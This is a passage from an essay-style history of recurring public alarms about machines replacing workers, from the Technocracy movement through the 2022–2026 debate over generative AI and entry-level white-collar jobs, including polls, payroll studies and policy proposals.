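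Interest in AI did not decline in the same way. Articles about AI in health care increased until 2019, and newspapers had a new political worry in deepfakes, fabricated videos of real people. *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) found that coverage of robots, algorithms and AI in Austria was still increasing in 2018, when its data end. Of the 462 articles in its sample that mentioned any risk, 101 mentioned job loss, making it the second most common risk after the shortcomings of the technology. Journalists also wrote about bias, privacy and loss of control, so jobs received only part of the attention given to AI.

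Concern in polls did not fall along with the number of articles about work. In 2015, the year before the articles peaked, 65 percent of Americans told Pew that robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work now done by humans within 50 years. In December 2018, 82 percent expected this by 2050, only about 30 years away. Pew asked the first question by telephone and the second online, which may explain part of the difference, but the figures are hard to read as a decline.

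People were far less worried about their own jobs. Gallup found that 13 percent of American workers worried in 2017 that technology would make their job obsolete, and 15 percent in 2021. Most people expected machines to take over a great deal of work, but few expected to be replaced themselves. Both opinions were about as common after newspaper coverage faded as before. This is the clearest case so far of concern outlasting news coverage, partly because few polls from earlier alarms repeated a question.

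### Full employment, late cars and the pandemic

Low unemployment, the usual explanation for why the alarm faded, probably did more to stop it from reviving in 2019 than to end it in 2017. American unemployment had been falling since 2010, and newspaper coverage grew for most of that time, even as the rate dropped from 7.4 percent in 2013 to 4.9 percent in 2016. The slump helped to start the alarm, but cheaper computing and a run of striking demonstrations kept it going after the slump had ended, such as the victory of a Google DeepMind program over one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. In September 2019 unemployment fell to 3.5 percent, the lowest rate in fifty years, and pay was rising fastest for the low-paid workers whom Frey and Osborne had thought most exposed.

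The best-known demonstrations had also disappointed by then. A cancer centre in Texas gave up on a project to use Watson in treating patients after spending $62 million. Elon Musk had promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, but it did not. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the company suspended its trials. Meanwhile, the trucking industry estimated that it was short of about 60,000 drivers, whom Yang had expected to be among the first to lose their jobs. These delays did not prove that the engineers would fail. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020.

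By then the pandemic had drawn attention away from automation. American unemployment jumped from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.8 percent in April, clearly because of the virus rather than machines. Some economists expected firms to automate faster, since robots could not be infected. But when shops and restaurants reopened, they could not find enough staff, and by March 2022 there were nearly two vacancies for every unemployed American.

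## 2022 to 2026: generative AI and jobs

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when American employers were still struggling to fill vacancies and unemployment was 3.6 percent. The chatbot ran on a large language model, a program that can write, summarise, translate and produce computer code after being trained on huge amounts of text. Watson and the driverless cars had been demonstrations, but anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT on their own work. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Málaga, found 273 headlines about AI in ten European and American newspapers in the six months before the launch and 1,409 in the six months after. Those headlines covered every aspect of AI, so the count shows a jump in attention to the technology, not specifically to its effect on jobs.

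In March 2023 Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of 19 percent. The same month, economists at Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation.

Many later studies rank occupations by Eloundou's measure of exposure, which Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A task counts in full if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as half a task if the model would also need extra software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and the model could halve the time for three of them alone and for four more with extra software, the score is (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5. On a similar scale,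 Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, give computing and mathematical occupations an average of 0.74 and construction 0.07. A high score means only that people could do the work faster. As with the factory that halved its labour, the number of jobs then depends on how much more of the work customers want.

### The warnings and the polls

Alarm about jobs grew much louder in 2025. In late May Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, later said that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling*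 that both have since walked back their timelines.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of Americans said they expected AI to leave fewer jobs for people, up from 56 percent a year earlier. The average American put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22 percent, higher than during the financial crisis, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (May 2026).

The Economist does not name the survey behind the 22 percent, but it is probably the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers, which asks people how likely they or their spouse are to lose a job they want to keep in the next five years. A 22 percent chance over five years is about 5 percent a year, which is not absurdly high, since American employers lay off or dismiss about 1 percent of their workers in an ordinary month. It is stranger that the figure was higher than in 2009, when unemployment reached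 10 percent. The Economist blames AI, but people's estimates of their chance of losing a job do not show why they think they might lose it.

In another poll, nearly one in five workers thought AI or automation was "very" or "somewhat" likely to replace them. In 2021, 15 percent told Gallup they worried about technology making their job obsolete. The questions differ, but most people still seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs.

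### Young workers in exposed jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of *Race Against the Machine* (2011), also produced the best-known evidence on AI and jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and they sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

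Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three grew by about 10 percent. The exposed groups therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay had hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly handed whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where they mainly used it to help with their own work. Young workers may have been affected more than experienced ones because AI is good at what textbooks teach, which is most of what a new graduate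 knows, and worse at what people learn on the job. According to Fortune (2026), the consultancy PwC analyzed more than a billion job postings and found that entry-level roles in exposed occupations increasingly required the skills of more senior staff.

Despite the decline, total employment at the ADP firms grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and employment grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

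Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

### Interest rates and earlier slumps

Frank and colleagues think unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI began to rise too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. They used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each broad group of occupations were to be claiming benefits. In exposed occupations, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and levelled off after the launch. The rise followed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. Once the researchers allowed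 for exposed occupations being more sensitive to interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's launch explained almost no more of the change in risk.

People who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, as the ADP records suggest, most of the effect will not appear in the claims. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that the gaps again opened before the launch. This is a more serious challenge to the idea that AI caused the decline, although the profiles include no jobs that started after December 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Frank's affiliations include an AI institute at Microsoft,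 which has an interest in the answer.

Meng and Chen, at New York University, checked the payroll result against public data. They compared the year to September 2022 with the last quarter of 2025 in 21 states, using industries instead of occupations. Their estimates imply the following changes in employment:

| Age | Exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 24 | −13 percent | +9 percent |
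| 35 to 44 | +2 percent | +7 percent |

Young workers in exposed industries ended up 20 percent behind young workers elsewhere (0.87 divided by 1.09), close to the 19 percent in the payroll records. Older workers in exposed industries fell about 5 percent behind older workers elsewhere, so the young did about 16 percent worse than exposure alone would explain. In the government's monthly household survey, the gap was 12 percent up to September 2026, but it shrank to 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, when Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month.

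They then applied the same method to earlier slumps, before generative AI. The gap was 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 one. Young office workers evidently do badly whenever firms stop hiring. But in those slumps exposed industries also cut older workers, whom they have mostly kept this time. The United States has also not had a recession since 2020, so something else has hurt beginners about as much as a recession would. It could be AI, higher interest rates or the end of the post-pandemic hiring spree.

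Studies of all workers have mostly found little effect. Danish researchers, whom Frank and colleagues cite, found that nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, with no measurable effect on earnings. They also found no decline in jobs for young workers that they could link to a workplace's use of AI. An American study of individual firms, however, found that those adopting AI hired fewer juniors. The Yale Budget Lab has found no significant change since 2022 in the mix of occupations among the most exposed jobs. Losses are clearer in small markets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writing jobs on one freelance website fell by 2 percent in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent.

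### 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a report on office careers. RAISE US is a nonprofit led by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb. It aims to help workers train for an economy with AI, and two dozen large companies and philanthropies back it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

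*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published by Axios, reports that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. The size of that gap depends on whether the earlier trend is the right comparison. The fall of about 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023 is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on a trend. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs in the same period.

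The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", much as Elmer Holland had said of banks and telephone companies in 1961. They offered AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) had reported in February that finance, insurance, information and business services had been cutting jobs on net for three years, a decline that began well before the latest advances in AI.

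These numbers can also be used to check Amodei's warning. If a third of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs were entry-level, eliminating half of those would put about 5 million people out of work and raise unemployment from 4 to about 7 percent. For unemployment to reach 10 percent, firms would also have to dismiss experienced staff, or the newly unemployed would have to cut their spending enough that other people lost their jobs too. A broader definition of white-collar work would also bring the estimate closer to 10 percent.

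### Unemployment and the use of AI at the end of 2026

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. But the labour force also shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), so the number of people in work hardly changed.

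In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that the official unemployment rate looked stable only because people had given up looking for work. The November 2026 figures give this argument little support. Only 328,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them, and the number who wanted a job but were not looking fell by more than half a million in a month, to 5.5 million. Retirement and lower immigration are more likely reasons for a smaller labour force.

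Many people use AI at work, but few use it every day. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reported in November 2026 that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. In December, *Fortune* reported Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of businesses used AI, though the share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing. The effects on the whole economy could therefore be small so far even if AI is replacing people at firms that rely on it heavily.

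Cappelli (2026), a professor of management at the Wharton School, argues in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction* that adoption is likely to stay slow. Firms pay most of the cost of an AI system when they set it up, and save on staff only much later, if at all. Jobs also combine many tasks. If AI takes over the reports that fill a fifth of a school principal's time, the school still has to employ a principal. Cappelli suspects that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls "AI washing".

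The argument about bundled tasks gets weaker as AI systems take on longer tasks. Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. AI that could only write the report in 2024 may later also be able to collect the data, book the meetings and answer the follow-up questions.

### Warnings from the makers of the technology

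In earlier alarms, the people who made or bought machines usually defended them, as Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel did in 1955. This time the loudest warnings have come from companies that sell the technology. Their leaders see new models before anyone else, which is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but they also gain when customers and investors believe their products are powerful. Altman has noticed that such warnings provoke a backlash, according to The Economist, and now speaks of tools that "augment and elevate people".

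The workers at risk have changed too. Barrie Sherman's union warned office workers about the microchip in 1978, and managers lost their jobs in the downsizing of the 1990s. But Frey and Osborne's 2013 study, the source of the 47 percent estimate, still gave truck drivers a much higher risk than programmers. Eloundou's measure reverses that order. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Americans without college degrees were having one of their best job markets in years.

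Earlier alarms also arose when unemployment was low. Slichter and Clark wrote in 1928, when unemployment was about 4 percent, and anxiety about downsizing peaked in 1996 after years of falling unemployment. But jobs were growing quickly in 1996, whereas in November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 jobs. When firms do little hiring or firing, people with jobs are fairly safe, but those who lose one or have just left school have a hard time finding work. Such a labour market can frighten people without raising the unemployment rate much.

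The tone of the press has been changing. Four months after its May article, The Economist ran the headline "The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here". An October headline in *Business Insider* described white-collar business thriving "even as jobs dry up". Both headlines are listed in the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*.

### Could the fear cause the job losses?

Robert Shiller, whose epidemic model describes how stories about machines spread, argued in the *New York Times* on 22 June 2026 that fear of losing jobs to AI could help cause the losses. According to Roytburg's account of the essay, if millions of people expect to lose their incomes, they will spend less, and firms will sell less and lay people off, regardless of what AI can do. Shiller thinks this happened in the Depression. He argues that the crash itself could not have caused the slump, because only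 about 2 percent of American households owned shares in 1929, and that uncertainty about future income led people to stop spending. He also cites research showing that one of Roosevelt's radio talks in 1935 raised spending more in cities where more people could hear it. He asked the leaders of Silicon Valley to stop promoting the story that AI will take people's jobs.

During the downsizing scare of the 1990s, Americans kept spending even as more of them feared being laid off, so fear of layoffs does not always reduce spending. By November 2026, that fear and record-low consumer confidence had not pushed up unemployment.

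Cappelli thinks employers made some layoffs in anticipation of what AI might do. But in an experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do came to think it could automate more white-collar work, yet did not change their hiring plans accordingly. They expected higher productivity and new kinds of jobs instead.

If Shiller's fear came true, the cause would be a shortage of aggregate demand, though newspapers would probably blame AI. The government could remedy the shortage, as it did in 1964.

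A recession might also speed up automation. According to The Economist, almost all of the routine jobs America has lost disappeared during downturns. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu documented this pattern for the recessions since the 1980s. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found that after 2008, employers in the cities with the worst slumps raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere did. Morin's concrete plants in the Depression fit the same pattern. A firm that has learned to manage with fewer people in a slump may not rehire them when sales recover.

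Rosalsky (2026), in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?*, raises the possibility that a collapse in AI investment could cause such a recession, leading firms to use more AI even though it had disappointed investors. The reassuring figures of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what will happen in the next downturn. It will then be as hard to tell the effects of AI from those of the slump as it was with automation in 1961.

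### Proposals in Washington

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, wants the government to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. The National Commission recommended similar jobs in 1966, but it expected that only people whom employers had passed over would need them.

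Others want to share out the work. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a staff report that called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. According to the report, AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got this estimate by asking ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation machines could do, so it has the same weakness as Frey and Osborne's workshop, and ChatGPT is less accountable than the workshop's participants. The estimate is close to Rifkin's in 1995, when he thought machines could replace 90 million jobs.

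Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a more modest bill in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of it. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing mass-layoff notices to tick a box if AI or automation contributed to the layoffs.

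Better counts of jobs lost to technology would help, since economists have lacked good ones since the 1920s, but they would rely on employers' own explanations. A company may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway to impress investors, or leave AI out to avoid bad publicity or a new tax. Unfilled posts would be even harder to report accurately, because firms seldom record why they did not hire somebody. Yet the studies of young workers suggest that most of any effect would come through reduced hiring.

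## What the job alarms had in common and where they differed

Since 1928 there have been seven periods when many people blamed machines for joblessness or expected machines to cause it soon. Six are over. The table gives the American unemployment rate, in percent, for the year each alarm began, the year it was loudest and the year it faded. It uses American rates even for the microchip scare, which was louder in Britain.

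| Alarm | Began | Loudest | Faded | Productivity growth, percent a year | Emblematic machine | Best-known document | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocracy, 1928–33 | 4.4 (1928) | 23.6 (1932) | 24.9 (1933) | About 2 | Light-bulb machine | Energy Survey of North America | Howard Scott's disgrace |
| Federal inquiries, 1934–41 | 21.7 (1934) | 14.6 (1940) | 9.9 (1941) | About 2 | Tractor | Roosevelt's 1940 message | War orders |
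| Automation, 1955–66 | 4.4 (1955) | 5.2 (1964) | 3.8 (1966) | 3.2 | Engine-block line | *The Triple Revolution* | Falling unemployment |
| Microchips, 1978–84 | 6.1 (1978) | 9.7 (1982) | 7.5 (1984) | 1.5 | Microprocessor | *Now the Chips are Down* | Recovery; other causes took the blame |
| Downsizing, 1992–2000 | 7.5 (1992) | 5.4 (1996) | 4.0 (2000) | 1.5, then 2.5 to 3 after 1995 | Office computer | *The End of Work* | The long boom |
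| Robots, 2011–19 | 8.9 (2011) | 4.9 (2016) | 3.7 (2019) | Under 1 | Driverless car | *The Future of Employment* | Full employment and late machines |
| Generative AI, 2022– | 3.6 (2022) | 4.0 (latest, November 2026) | Not over | About 2 | ChatGPT | *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* | Not over |

The unemployment rates up to 1941 come from Lebergott's *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* (1957), and those for 1955 to 2022 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). The November 2026 rate comes from the Bureau's monthly release, *The Employment Situation*. Official productivity figures start in 1947, so the first two rows use the National Commission's average for the 35 years up to 1945. Choosing the year each alarm peaked takes some judgement. For example, dating the peak of the automation alarm to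 1961, when *Time* wrote about the "automation jobless", would change the unemployment rate in that row from 5.2 to 6.7 percent.

### Disputed rates before the war

Stanley Lebergott calculated the 4.4 percent unemployment rate for 1928 decades later, and earlier estimates were often much higher. In 1937, David Weintraub of the National Research Project put it at 13 percent of the labour supply. The American Federation of Labor, which began collecting monthly reports from its local unions in 1927, said in a statement printed in *Unemployment in the United States* that 9 percent of union members were out of work in June 1929, when industrial production was at a record. It blamed part of this on mechanisation. The figure covered only union members, who were not typical workers.

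Lebergott estimated employment partly from output, and the economist Christina Romer objected that output swings more than employment does. The Richmond Fed explains that his series therefore probably exaggerates the ups and downs. Correcting for this would raise the unemployment rate somewhat in the best years of the 1920s, but not to 13 percent.

The dispute over 1930s unemployment is about people on federal work relief, whom Lebergott counted as unemployed and Darby as employed. Relief jobs took 24 to 40 hours a week and paid about half of what an average full-time worker earned in a year. Lebergott wanted to measure the lack of regular work, and pointed out that Germany had counted men in its labour camps as employed. Counting relief workers as employed lowers the unemployment rate from 17 to 10 percent in 1936, from 14.6 to 9.6 in 1940 and from 9.9 to 6 in 1941. Darby was defending the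 theory that an economy returns to full employment by itself if nothing disturbs it, and the high rates of the late 1930s were the main evidence against that theory.

Darby's figures are better for judging how many people had no work at all, while Lebergott's are better for understanding why people were alarmed. By either measure, unemployment in 1940 was at least three times its 1929 level.

### What set the alarms off

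High unemployment does not explain the alarms. Unemployment was about 4 percent when the first alarm began, 5.4 percent when anxiety about downsizing peaked, and 3.6 percent when the present alarm began. In 1982 it averaged 9.7 percent, the highest for any full year since 1948 according to *Historical Unemployment Rates in the United States Since 1948*, yet Americans worried less about machines than they had in 1964, when the rate was about half as high.

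Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, observe that worries about technology have often appeared when economic growth was flagging, as in the Depression, the 1970s and the years after 2008. Keynes's essay also fits this pattern, since it followed a decade of poor economic performance in Britain. But the American economy was growing in 1928, and growing fast in 1964 and 1996, so the pattern accounts for only some of the alarms.

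Their observation also applies to the opposite fear, that invention is running out. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen argued that growth might be over because population and technology had stopped driving it, while federal researchers were studying how quickly machines replaced people. After 2008, Robert Gordon predicted that innovation would falter, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee warned that it was advancing too fast for workers to keep up. When the economy is weak, people evidently look for a deep cause, but they don't all settle on the same one.

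More of the alarms fit a narrower condition, in which output grows and jobs do not follow. That was true of the whole economy in the mid-1930s, the early 1960s, 1992 and 2011. In three other cases it was true of one prominent part of the economy: factories in 1928, large office employers in 1996, and white-collar work in the 2020s. The Technocracy alarm of December 1932 does not fit, because output and jobs were both collapsing.

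After the 2001 recession, Americans argued mainly about imports from China and the offshoring of office work to India, although conditions should have produced an alarm about machines. Output grew while employment kept falling until 2003, productivity rose unusually fast, and factories lost millions of jobs.

Fast productivity growth explains the alarms less well. Of the alarms in the table, only the one about automation clearly coincided with it. The alarm of the 2010s came when productivity growth was at its slowest in 75 years, according to ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017). In the late 1990s, productivity growth sped up and alarm faded. One reason may be that workers notice their pay, which often rises with productivity, but not productivity itself. In the 1960s, productivity and median wages both rose by more than 30 percent, by ITIF's figures.

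Every alarm had a machine that came to represent it, but equally striking machines arrived in years without an alarm. The personal computer spread through American offices in the 1980s without causing much fear of mass unemployment. Job losses may also come decades after the machine. Otis developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s, but the number of elevator operators rose to 114,473 in 1950 and did not fall to almost nothing until around 1990. When James Davis cited the automatic bottle machine in 1927, it had been in use for about twenty years. The timing of the machines matters most in the two latest alarms, because driverless cars, Watson and ChatGPT were new when the worry began.

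Documents and numbers have usually appeared after an alarm started. Rifkin's book came out three years after the jobless recovery of 1992, Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure two years after *Race Against the Machine*, and the Triple Revolution memorandum three years after workers left jobless by automation made the news. They gave newspapers a number or slogan to repeat. The BBC's programme on the microchip was an exception because it started the British alarm. The productivity statistics of 1927, which came out months before Slichter's article, may be another.

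An expert's authority alone has not been enough to set off an alarm. ITIF's *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of self-regulating machines, who warned in 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment beside which "the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke". Unemployment was 3.3 percent the next year, and no alarm followed. Leontief, a Nobel laureate, made a memorable comparison between workers and horses in 1983, but his warning had little more effect.

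The lack of a rival explanation accounts best for the awkward cases. In 1982 people could blame the Federal Reserve, President Reagan or Japan, in 2001 China, and in 2020 the virus. In 1928 and 1961 there was no accepted explanation for why prosperity was leaving so many people out of work. But alarms also arose in 1932, when plenty of people blamed the banks, in 2011, when plenty blamed the housing crash, and now, when higher interest rates are a plausible explanation of weak hiring. A rival explanation may weaken an alarm without preventing one, especially when a new machine is attracting attention. This test is also the easiest to fudge, because a historian who knows how much alarm there was can adjust their judgment of the other explanations to fit.

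### Occupational change since 1850

People who sound the alarm often claim that work is changing faster than ever. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, checked this against census records going back to 1880. They sorted workers into 20 broad occupational groups and added up how far each group's share of employment moved over a decade, regardless of direction. They call the total "churn". Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which added 1.7 and 1.4 points to churn.

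By this measure the most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's fell from 15 to 8 percent as people and goods moved from railways to roads. The automation alarm came during that period, but only after fifteen years of little alarm. The 1990s and the 2010s, up to 2019, had some of the slowest changes in the mix of jobs on record, yet Americans worried about machines in both decades.

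ITIF found much the same with a longer and more detailed set of occupations. It measured churn by comparing each occupation's growth with that of the whole workforce, adding up the gaps and dividing by the number of jobs at the start of the decade. With the 1950 list of occupations, churn was above 50 percent in the 1850s and 1860s, above 25 percent in every decade from the 1920s to the 1970s, 14 percent in the 2000s and 6 percent from 2010 to 2015.

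The last figure covers only five years, and doubling it gives about 12 percent, not far below the 2000s. Using a more modern list of occupations, ITIF puts churn for 2010 to 2015 at 10 percent, which doubles to 20, slightly above the 18 percent of the 2000s. Doubling is crude because some changes reverse within a decade. Still, the evidence that churn hit a record low in the 2010s is weaker than the evidence that it was far lower than in the 1960s, when it was 46 percent on the modern list.

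ITIF also tried to separate job changes caused by technology from the rest, which it admits was a matter of judgement. In every decade it studied, technology directly eliminated more jobs than it directly created. From 2010 to 2015 it created about six for every ten lost, one of the better ratios. This is less alarming than it sounds, because firms buy machines to save money, so making a machine must usually take less labour than the machine replaces. The other new jobs have to come from customers spending what they save, as Say argued in 1803. In the 1960s the fastest-growing occupations included janitors, secretaries and people who moved freight, none of which came from a new technology.

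Shrinking occupations lost the largest share of jobs in the 1940s, equal to almost 9 percent of employment. The losses included 557,000 farm labourers and 452,000 household servants. Yet there was less alarm about machines that decade than in almost any other, because war industries and then the postwar boom offered many of these people better work. The public seems to care less about how many jobs disappear than about whether other employers are hiring.

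The alarm of the 2020s is the first since the 1960s to coincide with unusually rapid change in the kinds of work people do. Deming and colleagues found more of this churn between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, and nearly all of the increase came after 2019. Retail sales lost 850,000 jobs in ten years, while the economy as a whole gained more than 19 million. The pandemic is an obvious reason for the faster change, and retail jobs began to decline years before ChatGPT. Yale researchers, quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, concluded in October 2025 that the mix of jobs was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widespread at work.

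Broad measures of churn do not distinguish between occupations that shrink through retirements and those that shrink through layoffs, or between a bookkeeper who takes another job in the same office and a farm worker who moves to Detroit.

### What made them fade

Of the explanations for why the alarms faded, recovery fits the record best. The alarms from the periods of federal inquiries, automation and downsizing all ended when employers were competing for workers, with unemployment at 4.7 percent in 1942, 3.8 in 1966 and 4.0 in 2000. Each ended five to nine years after the worst of the slump. In a summary of their paper for the LSE Business Review, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth write that the worries of the 1930s disappeared once growth returned. But output was back at its 1929 level when Roosevelt gave his gloomy speech in January 1940, so it would be more exact to say that the worries disappeared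 once jobs returned.

The late 1990s are the best test of whether economic recovery ends an alarm, because the alarm faded as unemployment fell even though computers were finally raising productivity. But alarms have not always faded with recovery. Technocracy lost its audience while a quarter of the labour force was out of work, and newspaper articles about AI and jobs multiplied from 2013 to 2016 while unemployment fell by a third. Recovery also does little to explain how the present alarm might end, since that alarm began when unemployment was already low.

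Refutation has seldom ended an alarm, mainly because it comes too late. Economists need years of data to show that a forecast has failed. The economist George Terborgh published *The Automation Hysteria* in 1966, when the alarm was nearly over. President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers responded earlier, writing in January 1964 that to fear the machine was a "defeatist view", but the Triple Revolution memorandum appeared two months later and hundreds of newspapers covered it. The 9 percent estimate, which many people took as a correction of the 47 percent estimate, also came out in time, in 2016. Newspaper coverage then declined, but the share of Americans who expected machines to take over much of the work did not.

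Policies have ended alarms when they created jobs, as war spending and probably the 1964 tax cut did. Little evidence suggests that laws have calmed people simply by showing that the government was acting. Congress passed the training act in 1962, two years before the automation alarm was at its loudest, and created the National Commission when unemployment was already falling. This timing fits the 1985 finding that government is most active during or just after the peak of public concern.

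The idea that alarms fade when another issue draws attention away is harder to test, because the two strongest examples, the Second World War and Vietnam, also put people to work. The pandemic drew attention away from automation without putting people to work, but coverage had already been falling for about three years. Attention can also move within the same subject, as it did after 2016, when it shifted from AI and work to AI in medicine and faked videos.

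Technocracy, which depended on one man, was the only alarm that ended with its spokesman discredited. Robert Theobald was forgotten without scandal, and Frey and Rifkin kept their readers after events contradicted the popular reading of their numbers. The model that treats stories as epidemics might explain such cases, but a table like this one cannot test it, because the model predicts that every alarm will fade.

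### Concern and institutions after the headlines

Almost everything above is about attention rather than concern, because few pollsters repeated a question before the 1980s. ITIF cites surveys in which the share of American workers who felt secure in their jobs fell from 59 percent in 1987 to 47 percent in 2014. Yet job losses were falling for much of that time, from about 7.5 percent of employment per quarter in the late 1990s to 5.7 percent in 2015. The workers were not necessarily mistaken, since losing a job in 2014 could mean a longer search for the next one. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI*, more than 70 percent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Only repeated polls can show whether that share falls when news coverage does.

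The alarms also left laws and institutions behind:

- The Social Security Act of 1935 gave pensions to older workers, partly to take them out of the labour market.
- The Works Progress Administration began a monthly survey of unemployment in 1940, and the Census Bureau took it over in 1942. It is the source of the later rates in the table. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had to reconstruct the figures for 1929 to 1939 in 1945, as Lebergott explains in *Labor Force, Employment, and Unemployment, 1929-39*.
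- The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 lasted until Congress replaced it with a broader jobs programme in 1973.
- The federal income floor of 1972 for people who are old, blind or disabled descends in part from the guaranteed-income proposals of the 1960s.
- France cut its legal working week to 35 hours in 1998.
- New York State added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025.

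Downs expected the agencies created during an alarm to outlive it. Those that have done so mostly had another purpose. Pensions and unemployment statistics were worth having whether or not machines destroyed jobs. No federal limit or tax on machines has lasted. The only one that took effect, under the industry codes of 1933, ended within two years.

People also misremember the alarms. In 1966 the National Commission correctly predicted that work would continue. It denied that a wave of automation was coming, and asked Congress only to study an income floor for people who could not or should not work. Deming and colleagues write that the Commission wanted a guaranteed minimum income to carry workers through such a wave. Most signers of the Triple Revolution memorandum were writers, academics and activists, but ITIF describes them as business leaders. Readers who rely on these summaries might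 mistakenly conclude that official experts predicted mass unemployment every time and were wrong every time.

### What older history adds

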